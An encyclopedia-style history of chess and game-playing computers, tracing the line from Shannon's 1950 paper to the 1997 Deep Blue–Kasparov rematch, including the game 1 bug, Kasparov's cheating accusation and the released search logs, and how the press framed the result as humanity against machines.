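# Human-versus-machine milestones in games and science: Kasparov, AlphaGo and how machine wins are described to the public

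## Why did researchers set machines to play people at games?

Human-versus-machine milestones are events in which a computer program matches or beats leading human experts at a task that had seemed to need human intelligence. The best-known examples come from board games: IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, a program from the AI company Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Much of the press reported these results as a machine defeating humanity, and people have since described AI results in science and mathematics in similar terms.

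Both matches grew out of earlier research. From about 1950, people who hoped to build thinking machines wanted a task that would show their progress, and most of them chose chess.

### The Turk

The idea of a chess-playing machine is older than the computer. In 1770 the Hungarian engineer Wolfgang von Kempelen built a fake one, the "Automaton Chess Player", to entertain the Empress Maria Theresa. A human player hid inside and worked a mechanical arm through magnetic linkages, as the historian Ensmenger (2011) recounts in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* The figure wore robes and a turban, and people called it the Mechanical Turk. For 84 years its owners showed it around Europe, where it beat Benjamin Franklin and Napoleon. In 1783 it played a close game with François-André Philidor, whom many contemporaries thought the best player alive.

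Edgar Allan Poe published an exposé of the Turk in 1836. He was right that a person was inside, but his argument was bad. He assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to build as one that sometimes wins, and concluded that the Turk could not be a machine because it sometimes lost. A real chess machine appeared in 1914, built by the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo. It could play only one endgame, forcing checkmate with king and rook against a lone king.

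### Why chess

The first article on computer chess was *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), by the mathematician Claude Shannon. He admitted that the question was perhaps of no practical importance, but he hoped that solving it would act as a "wedge" into harder problems of a similar kind, such as translating between languages, routing telephone calls, orchestrating a melody and logical deduction. Unlike arithmetic, these problems call for trial and error and something like judgement, and their answers can range from poor to excellent rather than being simply right or wrong.

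Claude Shannon thought chess was a good starting point because its rules fix the legal moves exactly and checkmate is a definite goal. The game is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, and its separate squares and pieces fit a digital machine. He also had a philosophical reason, which was that people generally believed good chess takes thinking, so if a machine played well they would have to either admit that machines can think or narrow their definition of thinking.

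Most of this is also true of checkers and Go, so Ensmenger looks for the explanation in the culture around chess. Chess had a standard notation for recording games and a large published literature that programmers could feed to their machines. Many early computer scientists played chess, and IBM recruited chess players as programmers. Go had few players outside Asia. In the West, chess was also seen as the highest form of thought. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

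Chess players also had numerical ratings. The best-known system is the work of Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-born physicist, and the US Chess Federation had adopted it by the 1960s. Each player has a number, and the difference between two numbers gives the score to expect. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, and a win counts 1 and a draw ½, then A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

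A chess program that entered tournaments could get a rating on the same scale as people. A player rated 2600 should score about 0.76 points a game against one rated 2400. After each game, a player's rating rises or falls in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. Researchers working on language or reasoning had no comparable measure to show their funders.

### How a chess program chooses a move

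Shannon's article also set out the method behind most later chess programs. The program tries out sequences of moves and replies before it chooses a move, which AI researchers call *search*. In Shannon's small example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine resulting positions. The program gives each position a number, higher when it is better for White. Black will always pick the reply that leaves the lowest number, which is +1 after one of White's moves and −7 and −6 after the other two. White therefore plays the move that guarantees +1. Programmers call this procedure minimax because one side maximises the number and the other minimises it.

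In practice, a chess program can't search every variation to the end of the game, so it has to stop early and score positions in which nobody has yet won. Shannon counted about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side multiplies the possibilities by roughly a thousand, and a 40-move game allows some 10^120 variations. A machine that checked a million of them every second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

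The formula that does the scoring is the *evaluation function*. Shannon's illustrative version, written compactly, was

score = 200·ΔK + 9·ΔQ + 5·ΔR + 3·(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − ½·(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + ΔM/10.

The sign Δ means White's count minus Black's. The letters stand, in order, for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights, pawns, and doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses. M is the number of legal moves a side has. Suppose White has a rook where Black has a bishop and a pawn, and White has 35 legal moves to Black's 30. The score is 5 − 3 − 1 + 0.5 = +1.5, so White is better by about a pawn and a half. Such a formula can mislead badly in the middle of an exchange. If White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take one back, White appears to be nine points ahead, but Black's next move will cancel that lead.

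Shannon expected a chess program that examined every move to a fixed depth to play slowly and weakly. Looking three moves ahead for each side would take about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes a move on a very fast machine. Human masters were far more selective. In one experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a master thinking aloud considered only 44 positions. Shannon wanted programs to be selective too, following checks and captures a long way and dropping pointless lines early. He still thought a computer should "make more use of brutal calculation than humans", because it calculated well.

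The cruder method, which relied mainly on examining very many positions, became known as *brute force*. It improved with every faster computer, without any new idea about chess. After a brute-force program, Chess 4.0, won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned the selective approach.

### The fruit fly and its critics

According to Ensmenger, in 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended his use of expensive computer time on chess by calling the game the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of artificial intelligence. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, did much to spread the phrase. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989), McCarthy credited Kronrod from memory, dated the remark "probably in 1966", and guessed that Kronrod was answering physicists who wanted the machine for themselves. Kronrod later lost the directorship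 of his institute because of the physicists' complaints.

In McCarthy's view, chess was worth studying for what it would teach about thinking in general. He compared it to the fruit fly, which geneticists study because it is convenient. He imagined someone asking the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan why he did not work on elephants, which are far more useful. Morgan could have replied that fruit flies produce a generation in two weeks, live by the thousand in a bottle and cost little to feed.

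McCarthy did not believe that computer chess had served its scientific purpose. In 1989 he complained that it belonged to sportsmen and businessmen, who had little reason to publish their methods. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review for the journal Science, he compared the field to a genetics whose practitioners had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies for racing, in which case "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He named habits of human players that programmers had dropped or never reproduced: people consider only promising moves, reject a move because a similar one failed in a similar position, and divide the board into regions that they think about separately. On a board 8 squares by 32, McCarthy wrote, people would play almost as well as before, while programs of the existing type could no longer search deeply.

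McCarthy acknowledged a weakness in the objection. Early selective programs sometimes discarded good moves and played better when they examined every move, so anyone who wanted to win tournaments had good reason to drop selection. There was also a financial incentive, since from 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. Ensmenger concludes that chess taught AI little fundamental theory. Judged against the original ambition, he is surely right, because Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had valued a chess program only so far as it simulated human thought. Kasparov, in an essay written long after his own defeat, still called chess "a Drosophila of reasoning" and looked to newer, self-taught programs to prove it.

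### The early forecasts

Simon and Newell had also predicted when a computer would become world chess champion. On 14 November 1957 Simon gave an after-dinner address to the Operations Research Society of America, published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints its four forecasts in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and another would write music that critics valued. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. Simon acknowledged to his audience that the evidence was thin. He could point to a program that proved theorems, one that played a fair game of checkers, and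 several that played rudimentary chess.

The chess forecast took forty years to come true. When the philosopher William Rapaport emailed Simon to ask for the reference, Simon replied that he considered the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again (Rapaport and Simon 1998). His claim is fair about the direction of progress but not about the date, and the date was what made the forecast testable.

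AI researchers were overconfident, and critics mocked them. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, attacked the field in a 1965 paper and pointed out that a ten-year-old had beaten a chess program. In 1967, AI researchers at MIT had him play MacHack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt. He lost, and an AI newsletter reported it under the headline "But the Machine Can Beat Dreyfus".

The anthropology blog CASTAC reports that Dreyfus believed a computer could not beat even a child, in which case his single loss to Mac Hack Ⅵ proved him wrong. But *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017), which gives page references to his later book, says that he was reporting a game from 1960 and the poor state of programs in 1965, and that he called himself a rank amateur. His opponents also seem to have understood him as describing existing programs. In *The Artificial Intelligence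 of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the MIT mathematician Papert (1968) complained that Dreyfus wrote as if nothing had happened since 1960. Papert said the machine had won "effortlessly", but Simon, who watched, called the game "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers", meaning two weak players.

Papert argued that "can computers play chess, yes or no?" is a bad question, because some computers play chess to some degree and one has to ask how well. Chess ratings made it possible to measure this. At the end of 1968 the program MacHack was rated 1529, which made it an ordinary club player, since the average member of the US Chess Federation was rated near 1500.

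The other famous wager was made at a party in Edinburgh in August 1968, after the Scottish champion David Levy beat McCarthy in a friendly game and McCarthy remarked that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet £500 that it would not, and McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, each took half the bet (Levy and Newborn, 1982, *The Levy Bet*). Levy won the bet in 1978, when he beat the program CHESS 4.7 in Toronto by 3½ to 1½. He lost 4–0 to a later machine, Deep Thought, in 1989.

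Levy's story also illustrates a *frame*, the choice of what a report emphasizes, which suggests to readers what the event means. In one telling, Levy made a bet at a party about his own chess. In the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he describes the match as his time "to defend the human race against the coming invasion". The moves and the score are the same in both versions, but the second, whether or not he was joking, uses the *human-versus-machine frame*, in which one person stands for humanity and one machine for all machines.

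### What a match can measure

A match measures strength at one game, against one opponent, at a fixed pace, on a particular computer. A short match gives only a rough measurement even of that. If two equally strong players draw half their games, a six-game match between them will end level only about 23 per cent of the time, so roughly three matches in four will produce a winner who is no better than the loser.

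Researchers had hoped to measure intelligence, and that takes more than extra games of chess. One formal definition, by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, makes the difference plain. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, state it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ(π).

Here π is the person or program under test, μ is an environment such as a game or a maze, and V is how well π is expected to do in it. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. A chess match estimates V for one environment. Nobody can calculate the whole sum, because there is no general way to compute K. Schaul and colleagues suggest testing programs on a large sample of different games instead.

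People had treated chess as a sign of general intelligence because a person who plays it brilliantly can usually do many other things, but the same can't be inferred of a machine. According to the Computer History Museum, Deep Blue's makers said that if the building caught fire, Kasparov would run out and the computer would stay where it was. Schaul and colleagues observe that arithmetic, memory, chess and theorem proving were all once taken as signs of human intelligence, until machines became better at them. Shannon had written in 1950 that a machine that played chess well would force people either to admit that machines might think or to narrow what they meant by thinking. People mostly narrowed what they meant. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told the *New York Times* in 1996. "Now, I realize it doesn't."

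## What happened when Deep Blue played Kasparov?

Hofstadter made that remark in 1996, the year Kasparov first lost a game to a computer at tournament speed. In 1989, Kasparov had easily won two fast games against Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, which beat David Levy the same year. According to Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997), the team behind Deep Thought spent the next seven years preparing for a return match. Kasparov won that match 4–2 in 1996 but lost another 3½–2½ in 1997.

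### The first match, 1996

Kasparov and Deep Blue played a six-game match in Philadelphia in February 1996. Deep Blue won the first game in 37 moves. Kasparov studied its play for weaknesses, then won three of the remaining five games and drew the other two.

Before game 2, the IBM team misplaced the file that held Deep Blue's opening moves, and Kasparov won in 73 moves. In game 4 the computer crashed after Kasparov's 25th move, and technicians needed 15 minutes to restore the connection. Games 3 and 4 both ended in draws. In game 5 Kasparov offered a draw after 23 moves. The program could not respond to an offer, so its operator had to decide, and he declined "in the interests of science". Deep Blue then played a series of weak moves and lost. *IBM's Chess Players* (Bloomfield and Vurdubakis, 2008) collects these episodes from newspaper reports of the time.

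By the end of game 6 of the first match, Deep Blue's pieces were jammed in one corner of the board with no useful moves. Schaeffer and Plaat, computer scientists who worked on game-playing programs, write that most observers thought Kasparov's dominance would only have grown if the match had continued. Before the rematch, most experts predicted that he would score at least four points out of six.

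### The machine that came back in 1997

Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell had built chess machines at Carnegie Mellon University before they joined IBM, where Joseph Hoane became the third main member of the team. Most of Deep Blue's speed came from a chip that Hsu designed only for chess. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that one of his early goals was to see what would happen if he made a machine like Belle, a leading chess computer of the early 1980s, a thousand times faster.

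The 1997 machine was an IBM supercomputer made up of 30 linked computers, each holding 16 of the chips. The total of 480 chips is Hsu's own figure, but Schaeffer and Plaat, like other early reporters, gave 32 computers and 512 chips.

Deep Blue chose its moves by the method Shannon described in 1950, a search followed by an evaluation function. The ordinary processors worked through the first moves of each line and passed the resulting positions to the chips, which searched the last few moves and scored the final positions. Like nearly all chess programs by then, Deep Blue also saved work by alpha-beta pruning. In Shannon's small example, one of White's moves guarantees a score of +1. If the program has already found that move and then finds that Black can answer a different one with a reply that scores −7, it can drop the second move at once, because Black's other replies can't make it any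 better for White.

IBM advertised that Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, in *Deep Blue* (2002), report that this speed was typical for quiet positions and that the average over the longer searches of the match was 126 million. They also report that a three-minute search usually looked about 12 plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side) and followed forcing lines further.

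Deep Blue's speed and pruning both mattered. With 30 legal moves per turn, there are 30^12 sequences of 12 plies, or about 5 × 10^17. Alpha-beta pruning would cut that to about 2 × 30^6, or 1.5 billion, if a program always examined the best move first. At its average speed, Deep Blue examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes, enough for 12 plies even though it ordered moves imperfectly and searched forcing lines more deeply. Deep Blue took about eight seconds to make the billion evaluations that Shannon had expected to take more than 16 minutes.

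Between the matches, the team worked harder on the program's chess knowledge than on its speed. In its slides for the chip conference Hot Chips, the team ranked the chip's speed as "secondary" and aimed to put every evaluation term from the chess books on the chip, along with terms for every known weakness of computers. The 2002 paper lists about 8,000 features in the evaluation function, compared with fewer than a dozen in Shannon's illustration. People wrote these features by hand and set most of their values. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster (the highest title in chess), worked full-time on the program's chess knowledge from August 1996. Gerald Tesauro, an IBM researcher, helped tune the values with methods from his backgammon program, which was a *neural network*. A neural network's behaviour comes from many numerical weights that a computer adjusts on examples, not from rules that someone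 writes.

Deep Blue began games with an opening book of about 4,000 positions and the moves that grandmasters had chosen for it. When that ran out, an "extended book" raised the scores of moves that had worked well in 700,000 earlier grandmaster games. Once only five pieces remained on the board, Deep Blue could look up the correct result, according to Drexel University's *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE*.

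### The 1997 match, game by game

The rematch ran from 3 to 11 May on the 35th floor of a Manhattan office tower, with $700,000 for the winner and $400,000 for the loser. The audience watched on screens in an auditorium at street level.

| Game | White | Moves | Result | Score (Kasparov–Deep Blue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kasparov | 45 | Kasparov won | 1–0 |
| 2 | Deep Blue | 45 | Deep Blue won | 1–1 |
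| 3 | Kasparov | 48 | Draw | 1½–1½ |
| 4 | Deep Blue | 56 | Draw | 2–2 |
| 5 | Kasparov | 49 | Draw | 2½–2½ |
| 6 | Deep Blue | 19 | Deep Blue won | 2½–3½ |

Kasparov had prepared what players called an anti-computer strategy. He planned to avoid early fights, which suit a fast calculator, and to play slowly until the program put its pieces on poor squares. This worked in game 1. He gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn, a trade that programs of the time tended to misjudge, and his advancing pawns decided the game. Schaeffer and Plaat note that Deep Blue missed a chance to draw after the queens came off. Even so, Kasparov's win looked comfortable, and many people predicted he would win the match easily.

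**Game 2** changed that. Kasparov, playing Black, chose a closed position, in which the pawns block one another and there is little to calculate. Deep Blue built up pressure on one side of the board until he had hardly any useful moves. It then played the move that people still discuss, bishop to e4 (written Be4).

Kasparov's only hope of freeing his position was to push a pawn from e5 to e4, opening lines for his queen and bishop. He had also left pawns for Deep Blue to take. A typical program of 1997 would have moved its queen to b6 to win them, giving Kasparov time for the pawn push. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and put its bishop on e4, directly in front of the e5 pawn. This won no pawns but left Kasparov with no way out. He wrote after the match that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger".

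Kasparov resigned eight moves later. People analysing the game on the internet discovered that he could have drawn it by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the king cannot escape. He would have had to bring his queen close to Deep Blue's king and let the machine take a bishop. Kasparov's assistants waited to tell him until lunch the next day, when he had had a glass of wine. He thought for five minutes and agreed, and later said that he had never before resigned a drawn position.

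The saving line was hard to see. A column in The Independent also called Kasparov's final position hopeless. Deep Blue had allowed the draw by moving its king to the wrong square one move earlier, and the consequences were just beyond the depth of its search. Kasparov may also have trusted Deep Blue's calculation when he should have done his own. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis cite two books on the match for the explanation that he assumed a machine with so much calculating power would have checked everything.

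In game 3, Kasparov began with a pawn move that masters rarely play, to get Deep Blue out of its opening book. He got a dominating position, then unexpectedly gave up a pawn. The queens soon left the board and the game ended in a draw. In game 4, with Black, he gained a large advantage when Deep Blue played without a plan. He was short of time, however, and headed for an endgame that looked winning but was not. Later analysis found at least one win he had missed.

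Kasparov's best chance came in **game 5**. On move 29 Deep Blue offered an exchange of queens that left it worse off, and Kasparov's advantage grew until move 44, when he moved a knight. Silver (2015), in *Komodo 8*, reviewed the game with Komodo, one of the strongest *engines* (chess-playing programs) of that time, and found that a rook check instead would have won in every line he examined. Deep Blue's records show an almost level score at that point, so it had not detected the danger either. The game ended in a draw by another perpetual check.

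Game 6 lasted less than an hour. Kasparov, playing Black, chose the Caro-Kann Defence, an opening he seldom used. On move 7 he moved a pawn to h6, a well-known mistake in that position. Deep Blue replied by giving up a knight for a pawn, which left Kasparov's king stuck in the middle of the board and most of his pieces on their starting squares. He resigned after 19 moves.

Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had mixed up the order of two moves, since h6 is safe one move later, and they pointed to his look of horror. According to Cape Argus (2024), Hsu says in *Behind Deep Blue* (2002) that the move was part of Kasparov's preparation. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* also describes it as a gamble that the answer was not in Deep Blue's opening book. A program that had to work out the position for itself would probably not have given up a knight unless it could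 calculate what it would get in return. Kasparov later gave much the same explanation, so a gamble is more likely than a mix-up. His look of horror fits this too, since he would have been watching the gamble fail.

### The bug in game 1

A popular account of the match blames Kasparov's defeat on a software error. Near the end of game 1, when Deep Blue was already losing, a malfunction made it play a rook move on move 44 that had no visible point and lost at once. A computer-chess forum discussion, *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, includes passages from Hsu's book that explain the error. A smaller version of the machine had given away a pawn in a training game against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen because an error in how the program handled its time limit made it play a random move. The same error returned in game 1, and Hoane fixed it that night.

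Ten years after Hsu's book, the statistician Nate Silver (not the Silver who reviewed game 5) made the story famous in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Campbell had told him in an interview that the machine had been unable to select a move and had picked one at random. Silver added a psychological theory, which an essay from the University of Houston retells. In this account, Kasparov spent the evening puzzling over the move with his own chess computer. He concluded that Deep Blue was luring him into a long line of play that he would lose, and that the apparent blunder showed how far ahead it could see. According to Silver's theory, he then overrated the machine for the rest of the match, and so resigned game 2 too soon.

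Finley, writing for Wired, attributed the bishop move in game 2 to the bug, and TIME repeated the mistake. The program's search records show that it chose the move in the ordinary way, and according to Hsu, Hoane had already fixed the bug.

The evidence for the bug is good, because two of the machine's three designers described it independently. The evidence that it unsettled Kasparov is much weaker. Campbell, on a programme carried by UALR Public Radio (2014), offered the idea as a theory and said he did not know whether it was true. Hyatt, a veteran chess programmer in the forum discussion, first dismissed the random move as nonsense, then accepted it when he saw the quotations from Hsu. He still called the psychological part "idle speculation", because he had never seen Kasparov say anything of the kind.

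Accounts from the time also count against the theory. Schaeffer and Plaat, who were there, say that Deep Blue's play in game 1 "exactly matched" Kasparov's expectations and describe him as exuberant afterwards. In an essay for Time two weeks after the match, Kasparov wrote that his strategy had worked perfectly in game 1, and that game 2 "left a scar in my memory". He may well have overrated the machine by the time he resigned game 2, but its play in that game is enough to explain why.

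### The accusation and the logs

After game 3, Kasparov told the audience in the auditorium that game 2 had stunned him and suggested that human players might have been making moves for Deep Blue, which made Campbell furious. Kasparov said he knew how computers played and could not understand how one could find Be4, which he thought only the best players in the world would see, and then miss an easy draw a few moves later.

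Schaeffer and Plaat explained that Deep Blue could search deeply enough to find the consequences of Be4 but not the draw by perpetual check. The draw may look simpler to a person, but whether a search finds it depends only on how many plies away it is.

Kasparov asked for the printouts of the machine's calculations. The IBM team refused but offered to make them public after the match. The dispute went to the match's appeals board, and the team then agreed to send the printouts for game 2 to a neutral expert, Ken Thompson, a computer scientist and co-inventor of Belle. According to a book by Leonid Shamkovich and Michael Khodarkovsky, a member of Kasparov's camp, Thompson still had no printouts during game 3, and the IBM team's manager, C. J. Tan, asked whether he still needed them. Shamkovich and Khodarkovsky called this stonewalling. Kasparov repeated his suspicions at the press conference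 after game 6, and in his essay for Time he complained that he still did not have the complete printouts.

IBM later put the logs on its website. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* dates their release to after the machine's retirement, although Benjamin says that IBM gave him copies in 1997. Hyatt posted the entry for Be4. At depths of 9 and 10 plies, the program ranked Qb6 first, with scores of 0.53 and 0.55 of a pawn. At 11 plies, Qb6 fell to 0.32 and Be4 moved ahead with 0.37. Time ran out during the next ply, and the machine played Be4. The log records a search of 199 seconds and is a better source than Schaeffer and Plaat, who had written that Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the move.

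Kasparov was also outraged by h5, a pawn move on the edge of the board that Deep Blue made in game 5, and he took it as further evidence of human help. Here too, the log shows that the program switched moves during its search. Castling was its top choice until a depth of 10 plies, when h5 scored slightly better.

IBM kept and published the logs itself and could in principle have edited them, so they are not proof, as several readers commented under Silver's (2015) article *Deep Blue's cheating move*. But programs independent of IBM make the same choice. Hyatt gave the position to his program Crafty on an ordinary computer. It also preferred the queen move at first, then switched to Be4 when the score dropped. Silver found that three leading engines of 2015 agreed with the pawn exchange that Deep Blue made just before the bishop move. They also found nothing wrong with the queen move, so long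 as White followed it with Be4 instead of taking pawns. Deep Blue therefore had more than one way to win and did not need human help to find one.

Kasparov wanted a rematch. In the Time essay he proposed ten games over 20 days that autumn, with the whole prize to the winner. He asked to see the logs of ten other Deep Blue games beforehand, and he wanted an independent organiser in place of IBM. The last demand had some merit, because IBM was both his opponent and the sponsor, so it paid every official at the match. Schaeffer and Plaat grant this but add that the same arrangement had not troubled him in 1996, when he won. Kasparov wrote that he did not want anyone to take his complaints as an excuse, since he had accepted the conditions.

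IBM declined a rematch, and Deep Blue never competed again. In a comment under Albert Silver's article, Benjamin attributed this to indifference, saying that IBM had nothing to gain from another match and was finished with chess, and that nobody had cared about the logs except "a bunch of conspiracy theorists". He may be right about IBM's motives, but the refusal ended any chance of testing under supervision whether the machine would find the disputed moves.

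Even a demonstration might not have settled the matter, because a failure to repeat Be4 would have proved very little. In 1996 Hsu told the interviewer for Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that the same program, running on the same hardware from the same position, might behave differently a second time. The chips worked in parallel and did not always finish in the same order, and when two moves had equal scores, the machine took whichever it found first.

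### The people on both sides

Grandmasters had a large part in how Deep Blue played, but Kasparov was wrong to suspect that one was choosing its moves during the games. Besides Benjamin, the Spanish grandmaster Miguel Illescas and several players from New York tested Deep Blue before the match. The American grandmasters Nick de Firmian and John Fedorowicz also worked on it, and IBM did not announce their part beforehand. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich wrote that this fed the suspicion in Kasparov's camp that he faced "an untold number of grandmasters".

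De Firmian made the strongest claim for the helpers, writing in 1999 that he had set Deep Blue's opening moves in both of its wins and that it came out of those openings with a large advantage before it "began to 'think'". This is convincing for game 6, which the knight sacrifice on move 8 all but decided. It is less convincing for game 2, where only the first nine moves came from the hand-made book and Kasparov played on until move 45. Schaeffer and Plaat blame Kasparov's loss in that game on a series of passive moves.

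The team could also change the program between games. They fixed the bug after game 1, and IBM's researchers said afterwards that they had become better at adjusting the program's settings during a match. This frustrated Kasparov, who could not count on a weakness from one game still being there in the next. He had won the 1996 match by searching for such weaknesses.

During play Campbell, Hoane or Hsu sat opposite Kasparov and moved the pieces. Hsu writes in the opening pages of his book, reproduced by Barnes & Noble, that they acted "merely as extensions of Deep Blue". That is accurate for the moves, but the match rules also let the operator offer a draw, accept one or resign, with or without consulting the machine. In game 1 the team resigned on Deep Blue's behalf. In game 3 Kasparov offered a draw after his 48th move, and Hsu conferred with his colleagues before accepting it.

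Kasparov had helpers too. The grandmaster Yuri Dokhoian and Frederic Friedel, a computer-chess specialist, were with him in New York, and his team used three computers in his suite at the Plaza Hotel to review Deep Blue's play between games. He already used a commercial chess program in his ordinary work, and told USA Today that checking an analysis now took him ten minutes instead of five hours. During games, however, he had no access to any of this, while Deep Blue could still use its opening book and its 700,000 grandmaster games.

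Some of the help Kasparov received may have hurt him. Schaeffer and Plaat fault him for refusing to believe that Deep Blue could be much stronger than commercial programs, and for choosing openings he rarely played. After the match, Kasparov blamed his poor preparation and bad advice, and said his greatest mistake was listening to computer specialists.

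## How was Kasparov's defeat reported, and who shaped the story?

Most newspapers and magazines reported the 1997 match as a contest between people and machines. Newsweek put Kasparov on its cover with the words "The Brain's Last Stand". Weber (1997) wrote in the New York Times article *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* that Deep Blue had "unseated humanity, at least temporarily".

That headline appeared in CyberTimes, the paper's online section. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis note that the same article also ran as "Swift and Slashing, Computer Topples Kasparov", which does not mention humanity. The article was more mixed than its opening. Lev Alburt, a former US champion, told Weber that the match was a show and offered to bet $10,000 that Deep Blue would lose to Boris Gulko, a grandmaster outside the world's top 50. Patrick Wolff, another former US champion, answered that this was real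 chess and that Kasparov had shown psychological weakness.

The Guardian reported the defeat under the headline "Deep Blue's victory proves giant step for computerkind". In 1996, when Kasparov won the second game and levelled the match, the same paper had printed "Man draws level with monster". Kasparov had supplied some of this language himself. *Kasparov vs. the Monster*, a February 1996 editorial in The Christian Science Monitor, quoted his phrase "this monstrous machine" and objected that Deep Blue was a souped-up relative of the office computer and that its builders were never sure it would work.

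The coverage was extensive. Keene's (1997) chess column for the Spectator, *How Kasparov lost*, reported that the result had taken up almost the whole front page of the Independent. IBM had prepared a press room for 90 people but accredited more than 300.

Charles Krauthammer, an American political columnist, wrote the gloomiest accounts. After Deep Blue won a single game in 1996, he called it "species-defining" in Time and complained that the New York Times had put the news on page A32. He argued that cars and cranes outdo only our limbs, but we consider thinking our speciality. He ended by quoting his ten-year-old son, who had cheered for Deep Blue because people had made it, "so we're just beating ourselves".

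Krauthammer's essay on the rematch, *Be Afraid* (Washington Examiner, 1997), makes a more careful argument. Grandmasters said they would have taken Deep Blue's play in game 2 for a strong human's, and Krauthammer concluded that the machine had passed a Turing test for chess. (In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine succeeds if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's.) Joseph Hoane had said that the Deep Blue team made no effort to imitate human thought. Krauthammer reasoned that humanlike play had therefore come from mere calculation, much as human thought comes from neurons, and he saw no reason why silicon could not one day produce consciousness too.

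The last step does not depend on Deep Blue, since anyone who thinks that minds come from physical processes could have taken it before the match. The match added a test, but a weak one, because someone who sees only chess moves can judge only chess, whereas Turing's questioner may ask about anything. Krauthammer called this "a very big caveat" but then gave it little weight.

### Reports that resisted the frame

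A week after the match, Saletan (1997), writing for the online magazine Slate, listed twenty reactions to it from least to most sophisticated, starting with "Computers are conquering us". Much of the list pairs an excuse for Kasparov's defeat with a rebuttal. Kasparov's supporters said he had only lost his composure, but he was famous for destroying his opponents' composure. Others said he had abandoned his usual style, but forcing an opponent to do that is an old way to win at chess. Saletan thought the accusation of cheating made as much sense as accusing a racing driver of pedalling.

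Saletan took more seriously the point that chess is a poor test of intelligence because, unlike running for office or writing a novel, it has clear rules and a single goal. But he did not find this reassuring. The Los Angeles Times had asked whether Deep Blue could get a joke or contemplate justice. He replied that nobody wins a promotion for contemplating justice, and that AT&T had eliminated 85 per cent of its telephone operators with the help of computers less intelligent than the operators.

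Schaeffer and Plaat, who worked in the field, objected to the press coverage. Articles they had read suggested that a Deep Blue victory would damage humanity's self-image as much as the work of Galileo and Darwin had. They thought this was false and blamed reporters for playing on fear of the unknown. They wrote that beating the champion was a milestone, but a small one compared with the practical problems AI researchers were trying to solve. A loss by Kasparov was "not a defeat for mankind, but a triumph", because people had learned to build a machine that gave the illusion of intelligence. They compared the Deep Blue team to Harry Houdini and the press to his gullible audience.

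This is a better description of who did the work, but it still treats humanity as one of the players and only changes the result from a loss to a win. Saletan also answered that point, arguing that IBM, not humankind, had paid the engineers and grandmasters who prepared Deep Blue.

### Who gained from the story

IBM publicly rejected the human-versus-machine frame. It stated on its website for the 1996 match that the event was "not about competition between people and machines". After the 1997 victory, the team's manager, C. J. Tan, said it was about how people use technology to solve hard problems, according to an AFP report published in the Taipei Times in 2022. The company promised uses for the technology in weather forecasting, drug research and finance.

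IBM did not keep to this line. Krauthammer's second essay opens with a remark by Louis Gerstner, IBM's chief executive, that the match was "the world's best chess player vs. Garry Kasparov". IBM's website carried a commentary on game 5 in which Malcolm Pein, of the London Chess Centre, said Kasparov saw himself as the "last man standing" in a mission to save chess.

IBM estimated that it received free publicity worth over $250 million in 1996 and $500 million in 1997, according to Schaeffer and Plaat. Marketing analysts cited by Saletan put the 1997 figure at about $150 million. All of these are guesses at what the same attention would have cost as advertising, and IBM had reason to guess high. Saletan gives about $5 million as the cost of building the machine, holding the match and paying the prizes. Business Standard gives the same sum for staging the match alone, which is easier to believe,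 since IBM had employed Hsu and Campbell since 1989. Even the lower estimate of the 1997 publicity is about thirty times that sum.

The effect on IBM's share price is harder to judge. Schaeffer and Plaat say that the shares rose by more than $4 after game 2 and by more than $10 in all, to a new high. According to The Irish Times' *IBM savours Deep Blue win*, they gained $3 on the first trading day after the match and closed at a record $170.50. That is a rise of less than 2 per cent, and investors had other reasons to buy, since IBM had recently returned to profit after heavy losses. IBM was still publicising Deep Blue three years after its last game. HPCwire's *News Briefs* (2000) reported IBM's announcement that Deep Blue was the first computer to earn a "Q Score", a rating that advertisers use to measure a celebrity's appeal.

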